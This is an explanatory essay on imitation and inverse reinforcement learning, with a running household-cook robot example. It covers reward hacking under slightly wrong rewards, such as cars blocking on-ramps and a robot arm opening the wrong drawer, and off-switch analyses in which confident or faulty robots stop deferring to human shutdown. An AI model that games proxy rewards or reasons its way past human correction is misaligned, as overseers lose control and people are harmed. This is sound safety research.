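Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, credit the bound to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. They note that it is tight, meaning that in some tasks the extra damage grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length makes the damage about four times as bad.

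### Correcting the machine in its own situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects the person's advice about the situations that the machine gets itself into:

1. Record the person and train a copy on the recordings.
2. Let the copy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the person what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new copy on everything, and return to step 2.

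If the resulting copy disagrees with the person at a rate of ε in the situations its own actions lead to, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person acts from then on. If the person could quickly correct any mistake, u is about 1, and the bound for the dinner falls from 100 to 1. If a mistake is irreversible, such as dropping the only chicken on the floor, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

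The two bounds also use different error rates. Agreeing with the cook about blackened onions and half-curdled sauces may be harder than agreeing about ordinary ones, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that ε will be small in those cases.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, where a badly steered kart falls off. A program trained only to copy a person's laps kept falling. More of those laps didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. DAgger added one lap of data per round, about 1,000 images, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell.

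In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A copy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles because it had no example of how to get out. Copies trained with DAgger also got stuck during training, but they received the expert's advice for that position and learned to get out.

DAgger goes beyond passive observation because it requires the machine to act before it is ready. This is harmless in a racing game, but in a kitchen someone has to let the robot burn things and then say what they would have done at each moment.

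### When copying holds up without correction

The T²ε bound takes ε as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* instead studies how many recordings the copy needs, and finds that the quadratic growth is often avoidable. The reason is easiest to see when the cook always does the same thing in the same situation, and the robot has a finite set Π of policies, including the cook's own, from which it picks one that fits all n recordings.

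Take any policy that would depart from the cook's actions at some point in a fraction p of dinners. It fits all n recordings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn). With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits all the recordings therefore has

p ≤ ln(|Π| / δ) / n

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recordings and δ = 1%, p is at most 0.18%. Even if each of those dinners loses all 100 steps, the average loss is 0.18 steps per dinner. Longer dinners help expose bad policies because each recording contains more chances for a policy to disagree with the cook. The error rate per step falls as dinners get longer, which cancels one of the two factors of T.

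The result requires the robot to use the same policy at every step. If it learns a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns. If the cook's choices are partly random, the number of recordings needed can also grow with the square of the length. But *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proves that under the favourable conditions, consulting the expert during training, as DAgger does, can't improve on plain copying without further assumptions about the policies.

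The paper's experiments used a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with trained programs as the experts. With rewards scaled to make long and short runs comparable, the copies did no worse on long runs than on short ones.

The argument works only if the copy can match the expert exactly. That is possible with buttons or words, but a steering angle can take any value, so a copied angle will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, if a deviation grows by 10% per step, one millimetre becomes nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

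This can happen even where disturbances die away on their own. The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert, and recordings that don't contain enough information to tell them apart. Each expert's corrections keep its own world steady but would destabilize the other. A machine that did nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it wouldn't act like either expert. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation of a difficult case, sending no control signals eventually worked better than every learned policy.

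The theorem also covers inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) if the machine learns only from the recordings and can't try anything out. It applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current situation and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation. Many current robots use other kinds of policies. Some commit to several movements at a time, and others use diffusion models, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. Both methods reduced the error in the simulations, and combining them reduced it further.

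Varied recordings also help, because plain copying avoids the exponential growth in error if the expert's movements are spread widely enough around the usual path. A robot therefore learns less well from a cook with very steady habits than from one whose movements vary a little. The theoretical case for copying is stronger for language models, which choose from a fixed list of tokens, than for robots.

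### Copying the wrong cue

A system that copies people can also fail because it has learned to respond to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions very well, but when it drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never starts braking. If the dashboard is hidden, the network has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

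The brake light is only an illustration. De Haan and colleagues experimented with two control tasks and three Atari games, adding information about the expert's previous action to the copy's input. In the games, this was a small number in the corner of the picture. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without this information, and every network predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly.

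Copies trained without the extra information approached the expert's performance as they received more demonstrations, while those trained with it needed far more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the network that could see the extra number predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

Results from Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, show the same pattern in a realistic driving game. One network could see the car's past positions and the other couldn't:

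| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network that better predicted recorded driving had nearly twice as many collisions. Past positions contain useful information, but they also show what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing.

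An experimenter could test whether the dashboard light causes braking by switching it on and watching the driver. A passive observer can't do that, and recordings alone don't generally reveal which cues cause an action. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained one network that works with any subset of the cues hidden. They then tested subsets by letting the network act and adding up its reward, or by asking the expert. Thirty cues have about a billion subsets, so their program separately estimates how much each cue helps. On the two control tasks, it found the right cues after a few dozen trial runs.

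Designers who already know which cue is misleading don't need trial runs. For example, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses only recordings to handle networks that repeat their own previous action.

The general problem remains unsolved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases, including driving networks that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another case. Some researchers attribute the failures to feedback, in which the machine's actions affect the situations it faces next, rather than to confusion about causes. The paper calls the failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning" whichever explanation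 is right.

### Optimising a reward that is slightly wrong

If the onions turn darker than any in the recordings, a robot that has inferred the cook's goal can work out how best to continue without an example. But it must also have learned how good or bad such onions are, and behaviour in one kitchen may not be enough to determine that.

Planning makes errors in the inferred reward more harmful. Suppose a robot has correctly inferred that ordinary cooking is worth 1 per step. In 0.1% of the recorded moments, an empty pan is heating on the stove. The true reward for those moments is −5, but the robot has inferred 5.

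The average error over the recordings is only 10 × 0.001, or 0.01. But the inferred reward for keeping an empty pan on the stove is 5 per step, so a robot that can do this will keep doing it, and will lose 6 per step in true reward compared with ordinary cooking. If the cook had left pans empty a tenth as often, the average error would be 0.001, but the robot would still lose 6 per step. If the inferred reward were instead within 0.01 of the true one in every situation, the robot could lose at most 0.02 per step.

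Fluri and colleagues (2025), cited in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. Prediction error averaged over recordings gives little weight to situations the person rarely enters, but the robot may end up in those situations.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys for everyone, but the cars are rewarded for high average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But the cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let the motorway traffic flow freely and left everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Measured against the true goal, the result was about 25 times worse than with a standard model of human driving.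 Drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so records of normal traffic wouldn't have revealed the flaw in the reward.

They also prove a limit on the damage. Let r be the correlation between the true and inferred rewards over the person's own behaviour, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × ( gain in inferred reward − √((1 − r²) χ²) )

where χ² measures how far the machine's situations and actions differ from the person's. Take r = 0.9 and a machine that gains 2 on the inferred reward. If it does this by spending all its time on things that take up a fifth of the person's time, χ² is 4, and the true reward rises by at least 1.25. If those things take up only 1% of the person's time, χ² is 99, and the theorem allows a fall of 2.6. The theorem doesn't cover things the person never does.

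This suggests penalising the machine for reaching unusual situations. With such a penalty, the self-driving cars did about half as badly as the human-like drivers on the true objective. Penalising unusual actions, as developers do with chatbots, is less reliable in longer tasks. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy stayed close to the original's actions, giving slightly less insulin each time. The small differences built up, much as they do when a machine imitates people, and the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

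Further optimisation doesn't always do harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated many small artificial worlds, each with a true reward and a series of imperfect substitutes. They optimised each substitute harder and harder, and in 19.3% of the experiments the true reward rose at first and then fell. They also describe a way of stopping early that provably avoids the fall.

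### Learned rewards outside their training data

Designers wrote the rewards in the traffic and insulin simulations by hand. Learned rewards can have errors that nobody would write down. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a network trained to predict the true reward in situations that an expert policy had visited. Its predictions closely matched the true reward in those situations, but in a slightly different environment they would have led an agent towards an object that destroyed the goal, earning a true reward of zero.

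In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested learned rewards by freezing them and training a new agent on them from scratch. A reward network had learned them from simulated comparisons between pairs of recordings while the original agent trained alongside it. In one test, the agent was supposed to stay in the inner of two rooms. The original agent did so, which left little data about the outer room, and the network mistakenly assigned high rewards to parts of it. Some new agents pursued those rewards and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five separately trained networks removed the problem in this small environment, because they seldom made the same error.

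A test with a simulated running cheetah is more worrying for the plan to learn by watching first. When the original agent practised more between comparisons, it ran better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward did worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the data contained too little bad running for the network to learn how to score it. Recordings of a competent cook have the same gap, because they contain few of the ruined dinners that a robot just starting to cook will produce.

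Luo and colleagues found a failure that ordinary testing would miss. They trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a large network that estimates from camera images whether a robot has carried out its instruction. In simulation, this raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2% to 27.4%, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1% to 25.0%. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and hardly changed the wrong-drawer rate.

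The same thing happened when they ran the trained policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training:

| Training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations only | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Then optimising Robometer's reward | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Then optimising the simulator's record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer gave most failures low scores because the robot had barely moved anything. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress, so it scored far higher. The training method multiplies the probability of each outcome by an exponential function of its reward, so any outcome that scores well above the alternatives becomes more common.

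Suppose a robot succeeds 17% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 14% of the time and otherwise does nothing useful. The reward scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 respectively, and each outcome's probability is multiplied by exp(2 × score). After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the robot succeeds 37% of the time and opens the wrong drawer 25% of the time. The wrong drawer becomes almost twice as common even though the reward ranks all three outcomes correctly.

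Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict, before training, which of three arrangements would go wrong in a second task, where the robot had to stack a particular cube. Training raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't raise it in the other two. The researchers removed the undeserved credit by rescoring each attempt using images in which every object the instruction didn't mention was back in its original place.

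Robometer's rewards weren't inferred from watching one person, so this is only indirect evidence about IRL. But the mechanism doesn't depend on where the reward came from. If a household robot's inferred reward gives partial credit for a nearly right dinner, the robot could learn to make both right and nearly right dinners more often. A nearly right dinner might include a well-made nut tart for a guest who is allergic to nuts.

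### How cars learned to recover

Researchers have been trying to deal with these problems longest in driving. ALVINN, an early self-driving van, learned by watching a person steer. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau explains that a person who drives down the middle of the road never shows the network how to return there after drifting away.

A program created the missing examples. From each camera image it produced 14 more, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, so that the van seemed to be off course. It paired each with the steering that would bring the van back to the point the person had been heading for. The program also kept a varied stock of 200 examples so that the network wouldn't forget how to handle bends during a long straight stretch of road. After about five minutes of watching a person drive, ALVINN could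 drive at up to 20 miles per hour.

ALVINN also learned a wrong cue. On one dirt road with indistinct edges, the network steered mostly by a ditch on the right. It drove well one way, but on the way back the ditch was on the left and the van swerved from side to side. Pomerleau concluded that the training needed enough variety to stop the network from relying on such temporary features.

Much more data didn't solve either problem. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a network for the self-driving car company Waymo on 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. Another system gave the network a map of the road and the surrounding traffic, so it didn't even have to interpret camera images. Pure copying still wasn't enough. On a narrow street with a parked car, for example, the network would get stuck or hit the car, where a person would have edged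 past.

Bansal and colleagues changed the training in three ways:

- They displaced the car in some recordings by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then drew a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. These examples counted for a tenth as much as real ones, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.
- They added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The recordings contained no collisions, but some of the altered paths did, and the penalties taught the network to avoid them.
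- They hid the car's past motion in half of the examples. Otherwise the network could learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, and so never stop when it drove itself.

With these changes, the network drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights. Bansal and colleagues thought that more interactive manoeuvres, such as merging, might still require reinforcement learning.

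ALVINN's shifted images and ChauffeurNet's altered paths contain knowledge that didn't come from watching people drive. The designers already knew that collisions are bad. They also knew that a car half a metre off course should return to its lane, and they could calculate how. Nobody has a comparable formula for rescuing a curdled sauce, so it is unclear how far the method extends beyond driving.

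### Simulation, correction and silent trial runs

Recent driving research has mostly moved to training the network in situations that its own actions create. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) distinguishes two ways of running a driving network. In open-loop operation, the network predicts a whole path from one starting point and gets no feedback. In closed-loop operation, it chooses again at every step, based on where its earlier choices have taken it. A network that does well in open-loop operation can still do badly in closed-loop operation.

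DAgger trains in a closed loop, but a person would have to label an enormous number of moments. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) calls this impractical for large-scale driving. Reinforcement learning in a simulator needs no expert, and systems such as GIGAFlow rely on it entirely. But designers have to write the reward by hand, training is hard to keep stable, and the simulator often differs from real roads.

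Several methods therefore combine recordings with simulation. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) lets a network that predicts traffic run freely in simulation until it drifts from the recording, then trains the network to predict the recorded future from the drifted position. The method resembles ALVINN's shifted images, except that the network's own errors produce the shifts. It also resembles DAgger, but uses the recording instead of a person's advice.

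A recording is a weaker guide than a person because it shows where the driver went from the middle of the lane, which may not be where the driver would have gone from the edge. Also, if the other cars in the simulation only replay their recorded movements, they don't brake when the simulated car cuts in front of them. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* points to this limitation in earlier work.

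*ForSim* (2026) describes another combination, used to make simulated traffic behave more like real drivers. A system called RIFT first learns realistic behaviour by copying recorded driving, then learns to recover from its own mistakes through reinforcement learning in simulation. Like a chatbot trained in the same order, it is no longer a pure copy, so the safety argument for copying is weaker. The second stage also needs a reward, which brings back the problem of optimising a slightly wrong one.

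Before a system takes control, developers can also run it in the background while a person drives. The system receives the same camera images it would when driving and calculates what it would do, and the developers log every case where this differs from what the driver does. Nobody is exposed to the system's mistakes, and the log can reveal rare situations that the system would have handled badly.

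But the human driver still decides which situations come up. If the system would have steered 20 centimetres too far left, the car doesn't move left, and the system starts again from the person's position. A silent run therefore measures ε only in the situations the person encounters, and under the T²ε bound, that error rate can lead to 100 bad steps when the system itself drives. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a driving simulator, calls low error on recorded driving "necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability".

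Such a test can be misleading. If a company had run Wang and colleagues' two networks silently and kept the one that agreed with human drivers more often, it would probably have chosen the one with nearly twice as many collisions. A silent run can show that a system isn't ready, but to find out whether it can recover from its own mistakes, someone has to let it make some, in a simulator or with a person ready to take over.

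## Whether a system can tell that it has watched enough, and still accept correction

Someone has to decide when the month of watching is over. A robot that takes over the kitchen too early may pursue the wrong goal, so its designers want it to be very confident about what the cook wants. They also want the cook to be able to stop it if it is wrong. But according to one influential argument, a robot has a reason to let the cook stop it only while it is unsure what the cook wants. So the evidence that makes the robot confident enough to take over may also remove its reason to let the cook stop it.

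### A test for having watched enough

A robot can't calculate its true regret, because it doesn't know the true reward function. If it uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), though, it has a range of reward functions that could be the true one, and it can calculate its regret under each. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test:

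1. Draw many reward functions from the posterior distribution, given the recordings so far.
2. Find the policy that is best for the most probable reward function.
3. For each sampled reward function R, calculate how much this policy would lose if R were the true one.
4. Sort the losses and look at one near the top, such as the 95th percentile. If it is no more than a chosen threshold ε, stop watching.

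The loss in step 3 is the normalised regret:

regret(R) = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random)

Under R, V_best is the value of the best policy, V_robot is the value of the robot's policy, and V_random is the value of acting at random. A regret of 0 means the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means it does no better than chance. The division lets the designers set ε as a percentage instead of in arbitrary reward points. The percentile in step 4 is the value-at-risk, which banks also use to measure possible losses.

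Suppose the cook wants either an early dinner or a rich sauce, with β = 1, and the robot has seen only quick sauces and plans to make them. Its regret is 0 if the cook wants an early dinner. If the cook wants a rich sauce, its regret is 2, because always making the wrong sauce loses twice as much as picking one at random. After one evening, the probability that the cook wants a rich sauce is still 27%, so the 95th percentile of regret is 2 and the robot keeps watching. After three evenings, the probability is 4.7%, so the 95th percentile drops to 0 and the robot passes.

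With more than two candidate goals, the robot has to estimate the percentile from samples, and a lucky draw could make the estimate too low. Trinh and colleagues correct for this with the binomial distribution. With 100 samples, the robot should use the 99th smallest regret instead of the 95th to be 95% confident that it isn't underestimating the percentile. With fewer than 59 samples, even using the largest regret doesn't give that much confidence.

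### How the test performed

In grids of 25 squares with four features, the bound on regret was close to zero after five or six demonstrations, and it was almost always above the true regret, as it should be. Trinh and colleagues calculate that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee would require about 1.6 million demonstrations to bring normalised regret down to 10% in such worlds. But that guarantee needs no prior over rewards and no β, so the reduction in demonstrations comes partly from extra assumptions.

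Trinh and colleagues also compared their test with two simpler rules in four simulated tasks. One rule stops when the robot's policy has stayed the same for several consecutive demonstrations. In grid and driving tasks, it stopped slightly earlier than their test but was much less accurate about whether the robot had learned enough. A policy can stay the same because the recent demonstrations all contained the same information. The other rule sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the robot predicts all of them. It was about as accurate as their test but needed many more demonstrations.

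Eleven people then taught a simulated robot in the grid and driving tasks, without knowing which stopping rule was in use. Afterwards, they rated the result from 1 to 5.

| | Regret test | Policy unchanged | Held-out demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of situations demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: rating | 4.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Driving: share of situations demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
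| Driving: rating | 4.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The regret test needed significantly fewer demonstrations. The differences in ratings weren't statistically significant.

In the simulated grid and driving tasks, each demonstration showed the best action in a randomly chosen situation. In the study, people chose the situations themselves and needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulations had, probably because they picked informative ones. A household robot that passively watches a cook make dinner gets neither kind of demonstration, so we can't infer from the figure of five or six demonstrations how many evenings it would need.

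### Passing the test with the wrong assumptions

The test measures whether the robot's remaining doubts matter. It can't detect an error that all the sampled reward functions share.

One such error is a wrong β. A robot that wrongly assumes β = 3 passes the sauce test after one evening. Another error is assuming that the cook knows about the butter in the freezer. At β = 1, a robot that assumes this passes after three evenings of margarine.

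A missing feature is worse, because the test can't reveal it however long the robot watches. If the robot's list of features doesn't include nuts, every sampled reward function treats a nut tart and a plain tart alike. The calculated regret of serving nuts is then zero, even if a guest is allergic to them. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the robot and the person share the same features. They also suggest estimating how reliable the person is before collecting demonstrations. In their simulations, the test wrongly declared success less than 5% of the time until about 20% of the demonstrations were bad. Those bad demonstrations were random noise, though, and it is harder to allow for a cook who makes the same mistake every time.

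A system can't tell that it has watched enough just by checking its predictions. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines a 2017 proposal by Milli and colleagues in which a robot follows a person's instructions for a fixed period, then takes over only if its model predicted those instructions accurately. Carey's counterexample is a robot that gives a good action and a bad one the same label because it can't tell them apart. Suppose the robot labels both salt and sugar "white powder". It correctly predicts that the cook will ask for white powder in the soup, passes the check, and then adds sugar when the cook wants salt.

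Low average regret can also hide rare disasters. Suppose the best policy earns 10 points per evening and acting at random earns 2. A robot cooks perfectly, except that on one evening in a thousand a pan catches fire and it loses 500 points. It loses 0.5 points per evening on average, so its normalised regret is 0.5/8, or about 6%. It therefore passes a 10% threshold, even if its reward function is exactly right about fires.

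### Acting cautiously

If a robot fails the test and has to make dinner anyway, it can choose a dinner that is acceptable under every plausible reward function. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a guest is allergic to nuts. A nut tart is worth 10 if the guest isn't allergic and −50 if they are, while a plain tart is worth 3 either way. The nut tart is worth 4 on average, so a robot that maximises average value serves it. If the robot instead judges each tart by the 5th percentile of its value, it compares −50 with 3 and serves the plain tart.

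The result depends on the cut-off, however. If the chance of an allergy is only 4%, the nut tart's 5th-percentile outcome is the harmless one, worth 10, so a robot following the same rule would serve the tart despite the risk. A robot that averages over the worst 5% of cases would still avoid it, because the allergy makes up most of those cases.

Trinh and colleagues suggest a related precaution for when designers already have a policy they know is safe, if not very good. The robot follows this policy until it is confident that its own would be better by some margin, such as 20%. In simulations, it was nearly always right about when it had reached that point.

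Caution works only if the set of plausible reward functions is neither too narrow nor too wide. If the set leaves out allergies, the robot won't be cautious about them. If it includes Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite cook, who wants the reverse of everything the cook seems to want, no dinner is acceptable under every reward function in the set.

### Asking about the gaps

A robot that can ask questions doesn't have to settle for a cautious choice when it is unsure. Trinh and colleagues let their robot request a demonstration in whichever situation had the highest bound on regret, which cut the number of demonstrations it needed by about 13%.

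In May 2026, Merker, Walker and Bobu went further in *Robots That Know What to Ask* by having the robot say what it was unsure about. In their example, a person shows a robot arm how to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time, but the cup passes a laptop at very different distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on the cup.

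To represent this, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own reliability:

P(path) ∝ exp( β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + … )

Here φ₁ is the path's total for the first feature, θ₁ is how much the person cares about it, and β₁ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product β₁θ₁ affects behaviour, so a person who doesn't care about the feature behaves the same as one who pays no attention to it.

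The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation among simulated demonstrators who did or didn't attend to that feature. A language model first removes features that people would probably consider irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the features that seem neglected and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. When it fits the reward function, it treats the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the features it named, and the old ones as evidence mainly about the rest.

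In simulation, this recovered the reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features. Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people guided a real robot arm. The learned reward improved slightly when the robot named the neglected feature, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It got slightly worse when the robot gave no guidance (−0.018) or showed its current behaviour (−0.016).

Most of that benefit came from how the robot used the demonstrations, since it knew from the question what they were about. Without the special weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used the weighting, they no longer differed significantly.

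Five months later, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the new demonstrations with comparisons, in which the person only has to pick the better of two movements. Before asking, the robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the features the person attended to, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of movements it expects to learn most from, usually one that differs in a neglected feature.

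In two simulated tasks, this method beat the standard way of choosing comparisons by 13% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% at best. In a study with 12 people, the edited starting point and an explanation of what to focus on each significantly improved the learned reward, and the two worked better together. People also found the questions easier to answer when the robot explained them.

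In both studies, however, the researchers told the robot which features people had neglected. A real robot has to work this out itself, and if it gets it wrong, it throws away good information. Explanations can also narrow people's attention too much. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few explained questions and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others.

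A robot that only watches could still run the diagnosis and report at the end of the month what it hadn't learned, but it couldn't find out whether the cook was indifferent or distracted. It might also miss some gaps, because a feature can be steady for reasons unrelated to the cook's attention. For example, if there is never a laptop in the kitchen, the recordings can't show how far away from one the cook would carry soup.

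### The off-switch game

The robot may still be wrong when it takes over, however carefully it has watched and asked, so the cook needs a way to stop it. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being stopped because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how uncertainty about the goal can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

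The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot has three options:

- It can act straight away and bypass the off switch, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A person who chooses perfectly lets the robot act exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. If the robot decides alone, it acts when the average of U is positive and otherwise switches itself off, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring to the person is therefore

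gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot's incentive to let the cook switch it off is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether U, the action's value to the cook, is positive or negative. Being switched off is evidence that the action was bad for the cook. Because the robot's goal is to do what is good for the cook, it has a reason to accept the correction without a separate rule telling it to obey.

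Suppose U is either +10 or −10:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of waiting | Value of deciding alone | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 9.8 | 0.1 |

When the robot is at least 60% sure of the action, the gain from waiting is 10 times the probability that the robot is wrong, so evidence for the action weakens its reason to wait. If interrupting the cook reduces that gain by 0.2, the robot waits when it is 95% sure but not when it is 99% sure. The original theorem assumes that waiting has no downside, and Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that its main results depend on this assumption.

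High confidence is less of a problem when the possible harm is large. If the bad outcome is worth −500 instead of −10, a robot that is 99% sure still gains 5 on average by waiting. So a robot can be confident about most things and still have a strong reason to accept correction, as long as it estimates realistically how likely disasters are and how bad they would be. Those estimates depend on the part of the reward function that the robot is least likely to learn from watching a competent cook.

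### When the person makes mistakes

If the cook sometimes makes the wrong decision about the off switch, the robot's reason to defer becomes weaker still. Suppose the cook is wrong with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, and the robot believes with probability p, at least 50%, that the action is good. Waiting is then worth 10(p − e), and acting is worth 10(2p − 1), so

gain = 10 × ((1 − p) − e)

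The robot should defer only if the cook is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 95% sure it is right and thinks the cook presses the wrong button 10% of the time loses 0.5 by deferring.

Sometimes this is the right result. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?*, by Milli and others, makes the same point about instructions. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises it, a robot with a good model of what an imperfect person wants can serve them better by not always following orders.

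But the same calculation lets a robot that wrongly believes it is right 95% of the time ignore a cook who is right 90% of the time. A robot that has passed a test for having watched enough will believe something similar about its own reliability.

Designers can't fix this by making the robot less confident than its evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

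### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows at least as much as the robot about whether the action is good. Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and found that even a robot helping a perfectly rational person can do better by sometimes not waiting for the person to decide.

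In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the available code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

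If the assistant always waits for permission, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code is old or new. With version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so they refuse. With version 2.0, it is worth 2, so they agree. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to 1.75.

The assistant in this example could simply say which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is one of the best policies. But if it can pass on only part of what it has observed, communication can make it defer less. Giving the person more information of their own can also have this effect. A household robot faces this problem when it has noticed something it can't easily explain to the cook in the time available.

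### When learning stops

The whole argument depends on the robot treating the cook's use of the off switch as evidence about what the cook wants. If the robot learns a reward function in the learning phase and then freezes it, being switched off stops the robot but teaches it nothing about what the cook wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot expects someone to let it go ahead with probability q, regardless of whether the action is good, waiting is worth q × E[U]. This can't be more than the larger of E[U] and 0. At 60% confidence in the earlier example, acting is worth 2 on average, but waiting is worth only 1 if the robot expects to be switched off half the time. A robot that watches first and then stops learning therefore has no reason of this kind to accept correction, even if it is still very unsure about the cook's goal.

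A system that keeps learning isn't guaranteed to defer to people either. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a robot might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not be certain that it will learn the person's actual preferences.

Carey's main example shows how bad the second kind of failure can be. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The person knows θ, but the robot considers the two values equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

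The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it prefers the risky action under both values. Nothing the person does can change its choice, and adding a shutdown command makes no difference because the robot has no reason to obey it. In 5% of all cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average result by 2.5. No strategy for the person can make up for this, since the best possible result in the other cases is 2.

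Uncertainty therefore protects the cook only against errors that the robot considers possible. The off switch is most useful for the others.

### Fully updated deference

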